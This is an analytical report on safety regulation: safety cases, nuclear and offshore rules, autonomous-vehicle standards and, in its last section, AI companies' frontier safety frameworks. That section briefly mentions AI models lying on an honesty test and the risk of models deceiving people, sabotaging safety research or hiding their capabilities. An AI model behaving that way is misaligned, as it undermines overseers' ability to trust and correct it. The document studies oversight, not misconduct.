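3. It shows that it has reduced these risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". It must take any further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. It also analyses particular dangers that killed people on Piper Alpha, for example whether the crew could shelter from smoke until they could escape.
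4. It describes how it manages safety and audits itself.
5. HSE's specialists assess the case and question the company about it. The company may not operate the installation until HSE accepts the case.
6. The company then has to run the installation as the case describes, have independent specialists check the equipment that the case relies on, and revise the case when something important changes.

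Acceptance means HSE considers the company's approach capable of controlling the risks if the company follows it. HSE does not certify that the platform is safe or that the company is following the approach, and the company remains responsible for both. Inspectors later visit the platform to compare it with the document.

Companies submitted all but one of 215 safety cases on time, and the last, from Norway, came a day late, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. Assessing them took much longer, and operators did not finish putting the system into effect until November 1995, according to Baily (1996), in *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. Detailed law continued to grow alongside the safety cases. By March 1996 the government had made four new sets of offshore regulations, as Hansard (1996) records.

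### What each type of rule makes easy to fake

Safety cases are one of several ways to regulate without prescribing every measure. In a 2003 article on management-based regulation, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer classified rules by the stage of an organisation's work that they affect. A rule can require planning, particular equipment and actions, or a particular result. They argued that requiring firms to plan makes most sense when firms differ too much for one set of measures to suit them all and the regulator cannot easily measure the results. Both conditions apply to preventing rare disasters on oil platforms.

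The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, use a slightly different scheme in their 2018 report, *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*. It separates rules about a particular cause of harm from rules about a firm's overall risk, and rules about means from rules about ends. The table applies the resulting four types to the petrol depot.

| Type of rule | Example at the depot | What is easy to fake | What the regulator needs |
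|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive: means, one cause | Fit an alarm at a set height on each tank | An alarm that is present but does not work | Up-to-date rules and inspectors who test the alarms |
| Performance-based: ends, one cause | The alarm must give staff ten minutes to stop the flow | A good result in an unusually easy test | A realistic way to measure the result |
| Management-based: means, overall risk | Find your hazards and keep a plan for controlling them | A plan that nobody uses, or one from a template | Specialists who can tell good analysis from bad |
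| General duty: ends, overall risk | Protect people from harm | Years without an accident, as proof of control | The ability to investigate and to prove fault |

The National Academies point out that people often mistakenly call management-based rules "performance-based". This makes the rules sound stricter than they are. A depot with a hazard plan complies with a management-based rule even if the plan has made no difference to the chance of an overflow. A safety case regime adds a duty to reduce the risk itself, but for a rare disaster the regulator has to rely largely on the company's own analysis to judge whether the company has done so.

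Regulators can also turn flexible rules back into rigid ones. Breger (2024) found that OSHA, the American workplace regulator, often promised employers flexibility when it wrote performance standards, but that people often forgot these promises once enforcement began. He concluded that it may sometimes be better to specify the measures employers must take. An employer who cannot predict what an inspector will accept has good reason to copy what the inspector accepted last time.

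The National Academies advise regulators to choose a design that suits their capacity to enforce it, and note that most real systems mix several types. This advice is sensible but hard to follow for a new technology, because a government that lacks the experts to write good detailed rules is also likely to lack the experts to judge a company's safety case.

### Ladbroke Grove

Britain's railways had safety cases from 1994. On 5 October 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit another train, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. Lord Cullen also led the inquiry into this crash.

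On the railways, each train company submitted its safety case to Railtrack, the company that owned the track and signals, and HSE was responsible for accepting only Railtrack's own case. Cullen recommended that HSE take over accepting the train companies' cases.

Haddon-Cave quotes evidence that Cullen heard about the safety cases themselves. An assistant chief inspector of railways called it "completely ineffective" to have outside consultants produce them. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, said that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Cullen found that train companies wrote their cases mainly to satisfy the regulations and were not thinking constructively about safety.

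Cullen had recommended safety cases in his Piper Alpha inquiry, and on the railways they failed in the way he had warned that detailed rules fail. Companies could treat writing a safety case as one more requirement to meet, as the Nimrod team did a few years later. Cullen wanted shorter safety cases and more involvement from employees, but did not recommend abolishing the cases. In 2006 Britain replaced railway safety cases with certificates for a company's safety management system, partly to follow European law.

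### The case against, and the replies

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, some Americans proposed copying the British offshore system. Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued against it in 2011. British companies and regulators work out each safety case largely in private, so the public cannot easily check it. The system also depends on a regulator with enough money and skilled staff to challenge the companies, and she thought American regulators had neither. Steinzor also objected to how much risk the British system tolerates. HSE's guidance allowed a worker's yearly chance of death to be as high as 1 in 1,000, if the employer had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it.

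Nancy Leveson also found in 2011 that most publications on safety cases gave opinions or advice on writing them and did not test whether safety cases worked.

The evidence is favourable but thin. HSE evaluated its own offshore regulations and reported "a substantial reduction in risk", while acknowledging that other factors were also at work. One of those factors was spending, as operators expected to have spent £750 million on safety measures by the end of 1990, before the regulations existed, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* calls the regulations a major step in the right direction but finds gaps in them.

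No accident on a British installation since 1988 has killed nearly as many people as Piper Alpha did. This is not strong evidence that goal-setting rules and safety cases work, because such accidents were already rare on British installations. Piper Alpha was the only one in the first 21 years of North Sea gas production. At that rate, the chance of having none in the 38 years since would be about 16%. The rate is little more than a guess, because it is based on a single event.

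Companies could hold an accepted safety case and still neglect the platform. Woolfson, in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market*, cites reports that 11 important safety valves failed to work properly when one platform shut down. He blames a political climate that favoured cutting regulation over enforcing it. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspectors looked at maintenance on nearly 100 installations and found that many companies had let safety equipment fall into poor condition. The safety case system allows for such inspections, in which the regulator checks the equipment instead of the document.

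Haddon-Cave is the best-known defender of safety cases, even though he examined one of the worst, the Nimrod's. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech to the oil industry 25 years after Piper Alpha, he warned of "false comfort" in compliance and repeated Cullen's view that safety cases should be aids to thinking, not ends in themselves. He thought that companies could misuse any paper-based method, but that a safety case done properly still gives people a structure for finding and reducing risks.

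This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to abolish safety cases because of the Nimrod, but it doesn't answer Leveson's complaint. If we count only the good ones as proper safety cases, no bad one can be evidence against the method. A more persuasive reply is that her complaint also applies to the alternatives, since nobody has tested most prescriptive standards either. Steinzor's worry about weak regulators is harder to dismiss, and the Gulf of Mexico is an example.

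### The Gulf of Mexico before and after 2010

Before Deepwater Horizon, the US Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling mostly through detailed rules, and its inspectors worked from a list of possible violations. It encouraged companies to adopt safety management systems but did not require them. It also collected the government's oil revenue, which gave it a reason to keep drilling going.

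Its rules did not require the pressure test that the crew misread on the night of the blowout, or explain how to interpret the result. A crew could comply fully and still draw the wrong conclusion about the well. The detailed rules shared this weakness with the tsunami standard at Fukushima Daiichi.

The agency did require one kind of plan, for responding to oil spills. BP's plan for the Gulf listed walruses, which don't live there, among the wildlife that a spill might harm. Someone had evidently copied the text from a plan for the Arctic, and the agency approved the plan. The same officials would probably not have done better with a safety case several hundred pages long.

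After the disaster, the government split up the agency and made a new body, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, responsible for safety. Since 2011 offshore operators have had to run a safety and environmental management system and have it audited regularly. Since June 2015 accredited outside auditors have had to lead those audits. In 2016 the bureau tightened its detailed rules on blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency. It relaxed some of those rules in 2019 and restored several in 2023.

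The presidential commission on the disaster had recommended something closer to the British system. The American rules do not go that far, because an operator can start work without first persuading the regulator that its hazard analysis is adequate. This requires less of the regulator and relies more on the auditors, whom the operator chooses and pays.

Goal-setting rules remove the excuse of having followed the standard. TEPCO could defend its sea defences by pointing to the standard that the whole industry used, but a British platform operator who finds a new hazard has to deal with it even if no regulation mentions it. These rules cannot make an operator look seriously for hazards, though, and they make it harder for an inspector to prove that the operator didn't, since a poor analysis is much less obvious than a missing alarm. It therefore seems better to keep specific rules for well-understood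 dangers, such as requiring an alarm on a tank that could overflow, and to ask for a safety case covering everything else.

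## What can regulators require so that the search for hazards continues?

A safety case, like a detailed rule, can go out of date, and the company that wrote it may be the last to notice. Regulators in several industries have therefore made parts of the search for hazards compulsory. These requirements matter because compliance shows that a system is safe only if people did the required work in substance, the standard covers the hazards that matter and uses current data, and its assumptions fit the system.

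### Applying new knowledge to old plants

In 2012 Japan's parliament created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, and gave it the power to order backfits, which its predecessor had lacked. The Authority's rules took effect a year later. According to TEPCO's *Response to earthquakes and tsunamis*, the tsunami rule requires an operator to base its design tsunami on "the latest scientific and technical knowledge". This guards against gaps in a standard's coverage, especially those caused by old data.

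The Authority used its power in 2019, when it ordered Kansai Electric to revise the ash assumptions for its three nuclear plants after geologists concluded that an ancient eruption of Mount Daisen had dropped more ash than previously estimated. A decade earlier, TEPCO had put off acting on similar evidence, an ancient layer of sand. The Authority let Kansai's reactors run in the meantime because it saw no sign of an imminent eruption. In March 2020, Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at its Sendai plant because it had missed the deadline for building a backup control facility against terrorist attacks.

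TEPCO's own figures are harder to judge. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its plant on the Sea of Japan, it allowed for undersea landslides and for several faults slipping together, and calculated a tsunami run-up of 7.6 metres. Units 6 and 7 stand at 12 metres, which leaves a margin of 4.4 metres, almost exactly what Fukushima Daiichi seemed to have under the 2002 method. The new margin deserves more trust only if it is based on a more complete list of earthquakes and landslides than the old list.

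A reassessment also depends on honest data from the operator. In 2020 the Authority learned that Japan Atomic Power had rewritten descriptions of rock samples from its Tsuruga site, where an active fault might lie under a reactor. In 2024 the Authority rejected the company's application to restart that reactor.

Since 2014, European Union law has required operators to reassess the safety of every nuclear plant at least once every ten years. France compares its older reactors with the standards for new ones, and in 2021 its regulator allowed the state utility EDF to run its 32 oldest reactors past forty years on condition that it made a long list of upgrades. Such reviews can still become a formality, as Japan's did before 2011, when they left out external hazards.

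Standards bodies have no such deadline. In June 2025 the IAEA's *Design Considerations for Nuclear Power Plants Against Tsunamis* noted that the agency was still revising its guide on flood hazards to include the lessons of Fukushima.

### Assuming that the worst has happened

Even the best reassessment produces a flood height that the sea can exceed. A rule on events beyond the design basis requires the operator to assume that the sea has exceeded it.

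After Fukushima, an NRC task force concluded that American plants could safely keep running but recommended explicit requirements for events like it, according to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). The NRC ordered every plant to prepare in March 2012 and turned the orders into a permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.155, in 2019. Under the rule (eCFR, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*), operators must plan for a natural disaster that cuts off all AC power and normal access to cooling water at the same time. They must be able to keep the reactor cores, containment buildings and spent fuel pools cool across the whole site, with outside help for as long as necessary.

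This rule's strength is that nobody has to predict which disaster will occur. TEPCO's emergency procedures had relied on AC power from a neighbouring reactor, which American operators are not allowed to do. No American plant has faced such a combined loss since 2012, so the evidence that the preparations would work comes from exercises and inspections.

But the rule requires operators to protect the emergency equipment only against natural events "equivalent in magnitude" to those assumed in the plant's design basis. If the same rule had applied at Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO would have had to protect its spare pumps against a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height in the licence.

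The NRC's staff had tried to close this gap. While they were working on the rule, American operators re-estimated the floods and earthquakes that could strike their sites. A 2016 staff draft would have made operators take the new estimates into account in their emergency plans. *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposed the final rule, says that roughly two-thirds of the plants turned out to face flood hazards beyond their design. At Palisades in Michigan, the new estimate for flooding from intense local rain was more than 25 feet above the original one.

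The commissioners removed that requirement and approved the rule by three votes to two on 24 January 2019, as Power Magazine reported in *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the majority saw no basis for finding that the requirement would bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection, which the NRC had to show under the backfit rule. The majority also pointed out that the NRC could still order changes plant by plant. Commissioner Stephen Burns replied that the change would "significantly weaken" the agency's most lasting response to Fukushima, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*.

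The majority's position is defensible if the plant-by-plant reviews, which began only as requests for information, lead to real changes. The backfit test is poorly suited to this problem because it depends on how much safer a plant would become, and for a rare flood that has to be worked out from the same kind of estimate that had just proved too low at so many sites.

The emergency plans could also go unpracticed. According to the NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis*, the commissioners deleted the requirement for drills, although the accompanying guidance still describes drills as part of an acceptable way to comply. The NRC estimated that the final rule cost about $110,000 per site, because plants had already done most of the work under the 2012 orders.

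In the European stress tests of 2011 and 2012, operators in 17 countries had to work out how much worse than the design basis an earthquake or flood could get before something essential failed. Engineers use the term "cliff edge" for a point where a small change causes sudden failure. At Fukushima Daiichi, the cliff edge for flooding was near 10 metres, the ground level around the basements that held most of the generators. Such tests make operators examine hazards more severe than those assumed in their licences. The European Commission reported in October 2012 that the tests had shown nearly every plant needed improvements.

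The stress tests happened once, and European regulators have since held joint reviews of one topic at a time, most recently fire. Britain took part, and Professional Security's *Nuclear review* reports that British sites met the required standards, but that the main lesson across the industry was to treat combined hazards better, including those involving fire. A review of one topic can easily miss such combinations if nobody checks, for example, what a fire would do to the flood defences.

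### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires companies to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", even if they already meet every standard. This duty can therefore cover hazards that a standard omits and systems not foreseen when it was written.

Lawyers disagree about how much a company must spend on precautions. On the stricter reading, it may refuse a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of a taskforce the British government set up to speed up nuclear building, says that in practice the nuclear industry takes this to mean a cost of ten times the benefit for a plant at the upper edge of tolerable risk. The factor falls to one where the risk is already very low.

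Suppose an automatic valve at the petrol depot would cut the chance of an overflow that does £20 million of harm from one in 1,000 a year to one in 10,000. Over 20 years the valve would prevent about £360,000 of expected harm (0.0009 × £20 million × 20). If the valve costs £1 million, a company that only compares cost with benefit can leave it out. If the company must spend up to ten times the expected benefit, it has to fit any valve that costs up to £3.6 million.

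The best argument for the factor is that people often underestimate rare disasters. If an overflow is ten times as likely as the depot's managers think, both before and after the valve is installed, the £1 million valve was worth buying on a plain comparison of cost and benefit.

Fingleton argues that the factor makes Britain an outlier, since under international radiation guidance decisions need only be proportionate, and that excessive caution has its own drawbacks, such as the extra gas burned when a nuclear plant isn't built. He also relies on a 2011 Supreme Court case, *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, in which Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law. Fingleton proposes replacing the test with a list of considerations, including whether a precaution would stop a desirable activity. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, by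 the law firm Burges Salmon, presents this proposal as a way of giving effect to Lord Mance's remark.

The same case shows how far a standard can excuse a company from the duty. Textile workers had lost hearing at noise levels below the 90 decibels specified in a 1972 code of practice. By three to two, the judges held that employers had been entitled to rely on the code until the late 1980s.

In March 2026, the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation instead of replacing it, and to have experts define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry by June. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that those definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

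The duty becomes a formality through "relevant good practice", the established measures that help a company show it has done enough. Fingleton found that companies and inspectors treat good practice as a set of requirements, and that some people even call it "regulatory good practice" by mistake. When Hitachi-GE proposed a boiling water reactor for Britain, some inspectors objected to how high it would lift spent fuel, citing a 30-centimetre limit from Sizewell B, a plant of a different design. One alternative needed a ramp 230 metres long, and some would have increased the risk. The inspectors eventually accepted the original design. Fingleton's taskforce had a mandate to find delays, and its report does not cite the evidence behind its case studies, so this example shows that a goal can become a checklist, but not how often that happens.

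One of his remedies carries a risk. He wants the law to presume that a company has done enough once its risk falls to a "broadly acceptable" level, unless there are strong reasons to think otherwise. This seems reasonable for radiation doses in normal operation, because people can measure them and the current target for the public is less than a hundredth of what the average person receives. Accident risk, however, is calculated. TEPCO's 2006 trial calculation put the chance of a wave above 10 metres at no more than one in 100,000 a year, so a neighbour's calculated risk of dying from such a flood would probably have been below one in a million, the British threshold for "broadly acceptable" risk.

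### Looking for hazards that nobody has listed

An inspector cannot easily enforce a duty to find unknown hazards, because she doesn't know which hazards have been missed either. Two standards for makers of automated vehicles are attempts to make such a duty enforceable.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm caused by road vehicles when nothing has broken. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and requires the developer to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous ones. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had classed the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then pulled over as planned, dragging her about six metres. The standard is meant for situations like this, in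 which a response that is usually sensible causes harm.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case. It also gives developers long lists of things they may have overlooked, and they must address each item or explain why it does not apply. After release, they must track measurements that could contradict the safety case or show that its assumptions no longer fit the vehicle. If the case claims that the vehicle almost never loses track of a pedestrian, the company counts how often it does, and too many lapses count against the claim even if nobody gets hurt. This partly addresses Leveson's complaint that safety cases reward people for finding favourable evidence.

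There is little evidence that either standard prevents crashes. Developers in the United States follow them voluntarily, and nobody has compared the crash rates of those who do with those who don't. Developers could also complete the standards' long lists as a routine, like the depot's hazard form, without looking for other hazards.

A regulator could ask for the Good–Turing estimate, which predicts how often something new will appear and is harder to fill in from habit. Suppose a fleet records 200 hazardous situations, 12 of which are of kinds seen only once. The chance that the next one will be of a new kind is then about 12 in 200, or 6%. If that figure stays high, the company's search is far from finished. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so it would be too low if the fleet moved to a snowier city. It also depends on what the company counts as a new kind.

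### Reports and independent investigators

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same descent and crashed, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA then set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA has run the system since 1976.

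Reports like these can show that people are not following a procedure, that a hazard is missing from the standard, or that an assumption no longer fits, but they depend on people recognising what to report. British employers must report certain injuries and "dangerous occurrences" to the HSE under the RIDDOR regulations. The law firm Watson Farley & Williams says that unclear terms have led to both under-reporting and over-reporting, and that the list of dangerous occurrences does not cover the full range of modern hazards. A fixed list of reportable events can thus miss the same hazards as the standard it should help to correct. The HSE began consulting on reforms in April 2026, partly to reduce under-reporting, according to Clyde & Co's *HSE launches public consultation on RIDDOR Reforms* (2026).

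Companies can also omit important facts from their reports. Cruise's first written report to federal regulators about the San Francisco crash did not mention that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. The company later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine.

Someone other than the regulator should investigate serious accidents, because the regulator may have contributed to them. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1975. The NTSB writes no aviation rules, so after the 737 MAX crashes it could examine the pilot response times in the FAA's guidance without defending rules of its own. Britain created an independent Rail Accident Investigation Branch in 2005, as Lord Cullen had recommended after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash.

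Such bodies are limited because they can only make recommendations. The NTSB first called for automatic systems to prevent train collisions around 1970. Congress made them compulsory in 2008, after a collision at Chatsworth in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them at the end of 2020.

### Taking requirements away

A supervisor who spends the morning on forms that reveal no hazards has less time to inspect the tanks. Removing such forms protects the quality of the remaining work, and it is an aim of the British government's nuclear reforms. The government wants short safety cases that the operator's own staff write and understand. It also wants operators to stop applying nuclear procedures to ordinary scaffolding and lifting equipment that have no bearing on nuclear safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has published revised guidance on clearer and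 more proportionate safety cases, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

The evidence so far is mostly about cost savings. Fingleton reports that the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection in a new building. Nobody has shown that the time saved in such cases went into finding hazards.

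The American backfit rule stops some weak requirements before they take effect. The NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment* reports that a commenter objected that the agency had not justified a proposed requirement to assess radiation doses from several sources at once, and the NRC agreed and dropped it. But the rule's test also removed the flood requirement. It applies to new demands on existing plants, so an old rule that no longer has any effect never has to pass it.

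Removing rules goes wrong when officials count them instead of examining them. From 2011, British ministers had to offset the cost to business of each new regulation by cutting old ones. The inquiry into the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block where 72 people died, found that the drive to deregulate had led the responsible department to ignore or delay even matters that affected the safety of life. A better rule would require anyone who wants to drop a requirement to name the hazard it was meant to control and show what controls that hazard now.

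### What the regulator needs

| Requirement | What it protects | Known way of failing | Who the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassessment, with power over old plants | Coverage and current data | The review leaves out external hazards, or the operator alters the data | Geologists and flood specialists |
| Preparation beyond the design basis | Coverage | Operators protect spare equipment only to the old level and skip drills | Engineers who can judge an exercise on site |
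| Reasonably practicable duty | Coverage and fit | Good practice hardens into a checklist | Specialists who can weigh risk against cost |
| Search for unlisted hazards | Coverage and fit | Developers treat the prompts as boxes | People who can invent rival scenarios and read field data |
| Reporting and independent investigation | Substance, coverage and fit | Companies under-report and regulators ignore recommendations | Analysts, and investigators in a separate body |
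| Removal of empty requirements | Substance | Officials delete rules to meet a quota | Inspectors who know what each rule was for |

These people are scarce. Fingleton says that companies without enough experts use the regulator's guidance as a "crutch", which is one way good practice becomes compulsory. The British government admits that pay for specialist regulators has not kept pace with the skills required and plans to raise it. The Environment Agency, which shares nuclear regulation in England with the ONR, told the Chancellor in September 2026 that finding enough nuclear expertise for both the reforms and its existing work would be "critical".

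A regulator that can't hire enough specialists would probably do best to start with drills and incident reports. Watching a crew try to start a spare pump takes less expertise than judging a tsunami model, and a drill is harder to fake.

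## Do AI companies' safety frameworks invite box-ticking?

The people who best understand the most capable AI systems mostly work for the companies that build them, which is partly why governments have let these companies write their own safety rules. A developer of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, sets out its rules in a frontier AI safety framework, which describes the abilities it would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Leading companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework and six, including the French company Mistral AI, that had promised one but not published it.

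So the company that has to meet the standard also writes it, runs the tests and usually decides whether it has passed.

### How a framework works

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. For cybersecurity, the revised version works in four steps.

1. OpenAI sets thresholds in advance, called High and Critical. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.
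2. Staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders.
3. The result determines the safeguards. A High model needs them before release. A Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.
4. The Group recommends what to do, and senior management accepts or rejects the advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and can reverse them.

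The test result in step 2 decides whether anything happens in steps 3 and 4. If staff underestimate a model, the framework will require too little, even if everyone then follows it perfectly. Boeing's hazard classes worked the same way, since rating an MCAS failure "major" meant the aircraft didn't need a second sensor.

### The pledge to pause

Many regarded Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as the strictest of the AI companies' safety frameworks. It committed the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

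Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and now works at Anthropic, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed a threshold, it could have had to slow down while competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead".

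Karnofsky's account suggests that a strict rule can distort the measurement it depends on. Removing the pause eliminates a reason to underrate a model, but also much of the purpose of rating it. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, unlike the other companies that weakened their frameworks during the study.

Other frameworks have escape clauses tied to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Holding back does little good if the same capability is already available elsewhere. But these clauses also let a company meet its own standard while the risk to everyone else rises, as long as its competitors are no more careful.

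### Grading twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI examined what the frameworks commit companies to do, publishing their results in December 2025 and revising them in March 2026. Drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, they wrote 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed all 780 scores. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

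Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, whose policy the researchers graded before the February rewrite. OpenAI scored 33% and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised far more without devising new practices.

| What a framework should contain | Result across the twelve |
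|---|---|
| A way to find risks outside the listed categories | Nine scored 0%, the rest at most 10% |
| A definition of how much risk is acceptable | All below 25% |
| Processes to keep the company in control of its own models | Median 6% |
| A firm commitment to stop if safeguards fall short | None above 50% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All 0% |

The result on acceptable risk makes it particularly hard to treat a framework as proof of safety. If safety means freedom from intolerable risk, a company has to say what risk it would tolerate before it can show that a model is safe. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no acceptable probability for such harm, whereas aviation sets one for catastrophic failures.

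Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present, and say they could not tell whether the process behind it was any good. A company could therefore score well with thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model, while a careful company that publishes little would score badly. Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which also counts things like safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its framework, which came third.

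The scorecard itself could become a checklist. A company could quickly raise its score by adding a paragraph on unknown risks without looking for any.

### Who checks whether companies follow them?

According to Gallagher, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts from 30 countries, found that it remains uncertain how well AI companies' safety frameworks work, and that outside assessments of whether companies comply with them are still limited.

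Some companies have promised such checks. G42 committed to a yearly external audit of its compliance. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written every required report on a model without judging whether the reports were right. The Nimrod safety case needed a reviewer who would check whether its contents were right. OpenAI promised outside testing of its security controls and safeguards, but not an audit of whether it followed its framework.

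### Writing the test and passing it

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks when AI companies change or break their safety policies, and she thinks companies have been assessing themselves against a weak standard. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework with an unusually clear limit. xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

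That model complied with the rule. But a model that lies 49% of the time on the test is hardly different from one that lies 51% of the time, and xAI had given no reason to think danger begins at 50%. This doesn't show that xAI adjusted the model to get under the limit. The coding model's exemption was the more serious departure.

Google's case is less clear. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and it scored 84.6% on one reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said Google had also done additional evaluations. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own documentation, a week after the Deep Think update.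 The Midas Project infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model, which the timing makes plausible but doesn't prove. If the inference is right, Google treated a new system as a minor change to one it had already assessed, much as the rules for modified aircraft let Boeing leave the old angle-of-attack sensors out of its assessment.

Critics also object to working from a fixed list of risks. A commentary on the 2025 revision, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticizes the framework for applying only to named threats that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The "measurable" condition is the most harmful, because a hazard that nobody knows how to measure stays off the list, and then nobody has a duty to work on measuring it. OpenAI's first framework described its categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and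 set up a dedicated team effort to find new ones, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the revision.

### The case for imperfect frameworks

Karnofsky argued in 2024 that companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them with experience, instead of waiting until someone could write good ones. Had they waited, they would have trained the models anyway, without any commitments. Even a poor framework obliges a company to run tests and to say beforehand which results would worry it.

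A published commitment also gives outsiders something to hold the company to. The Midas Project could criticise xAI's 71.9% only because xAI had published a limit of 50%. Stelling and colleagues argue that once G42 has promised an annual audit, it is harder for a larger company to say that such audits are impractical. However, smaller companies may find it easy to promise things that nobody will press them to do.

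Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes as an opponent, thinks California's AI safety law is arguably right to let companies choose their own measures, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best ones. The Robens committee had criticized detailed factory rules on similar grounds.

Karnofsky's approach depends on frameworks getting better with each revision, and the record up to early 2026 was poor. Both frameworks that changed while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them became vaguer in several places. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, then changed this to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates". xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would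 discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because their investors would not tolerate falling behind.

The record isn't entirely one-sided. Google DeepMind's revised framework covers more categories of risk than any of the others, and a company may simplify a public document while tightening its internal practices. Outsiders usually can't tell whether this has happened, which is a good reason for audits.

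### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the accompanying safety report, OpenAI described this as the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework called for protection against misalignment (deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do) when staff use the model heavily inside the company. The group said these measures did not appear to be in place before the release. The allegation had legal weight because California's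 SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

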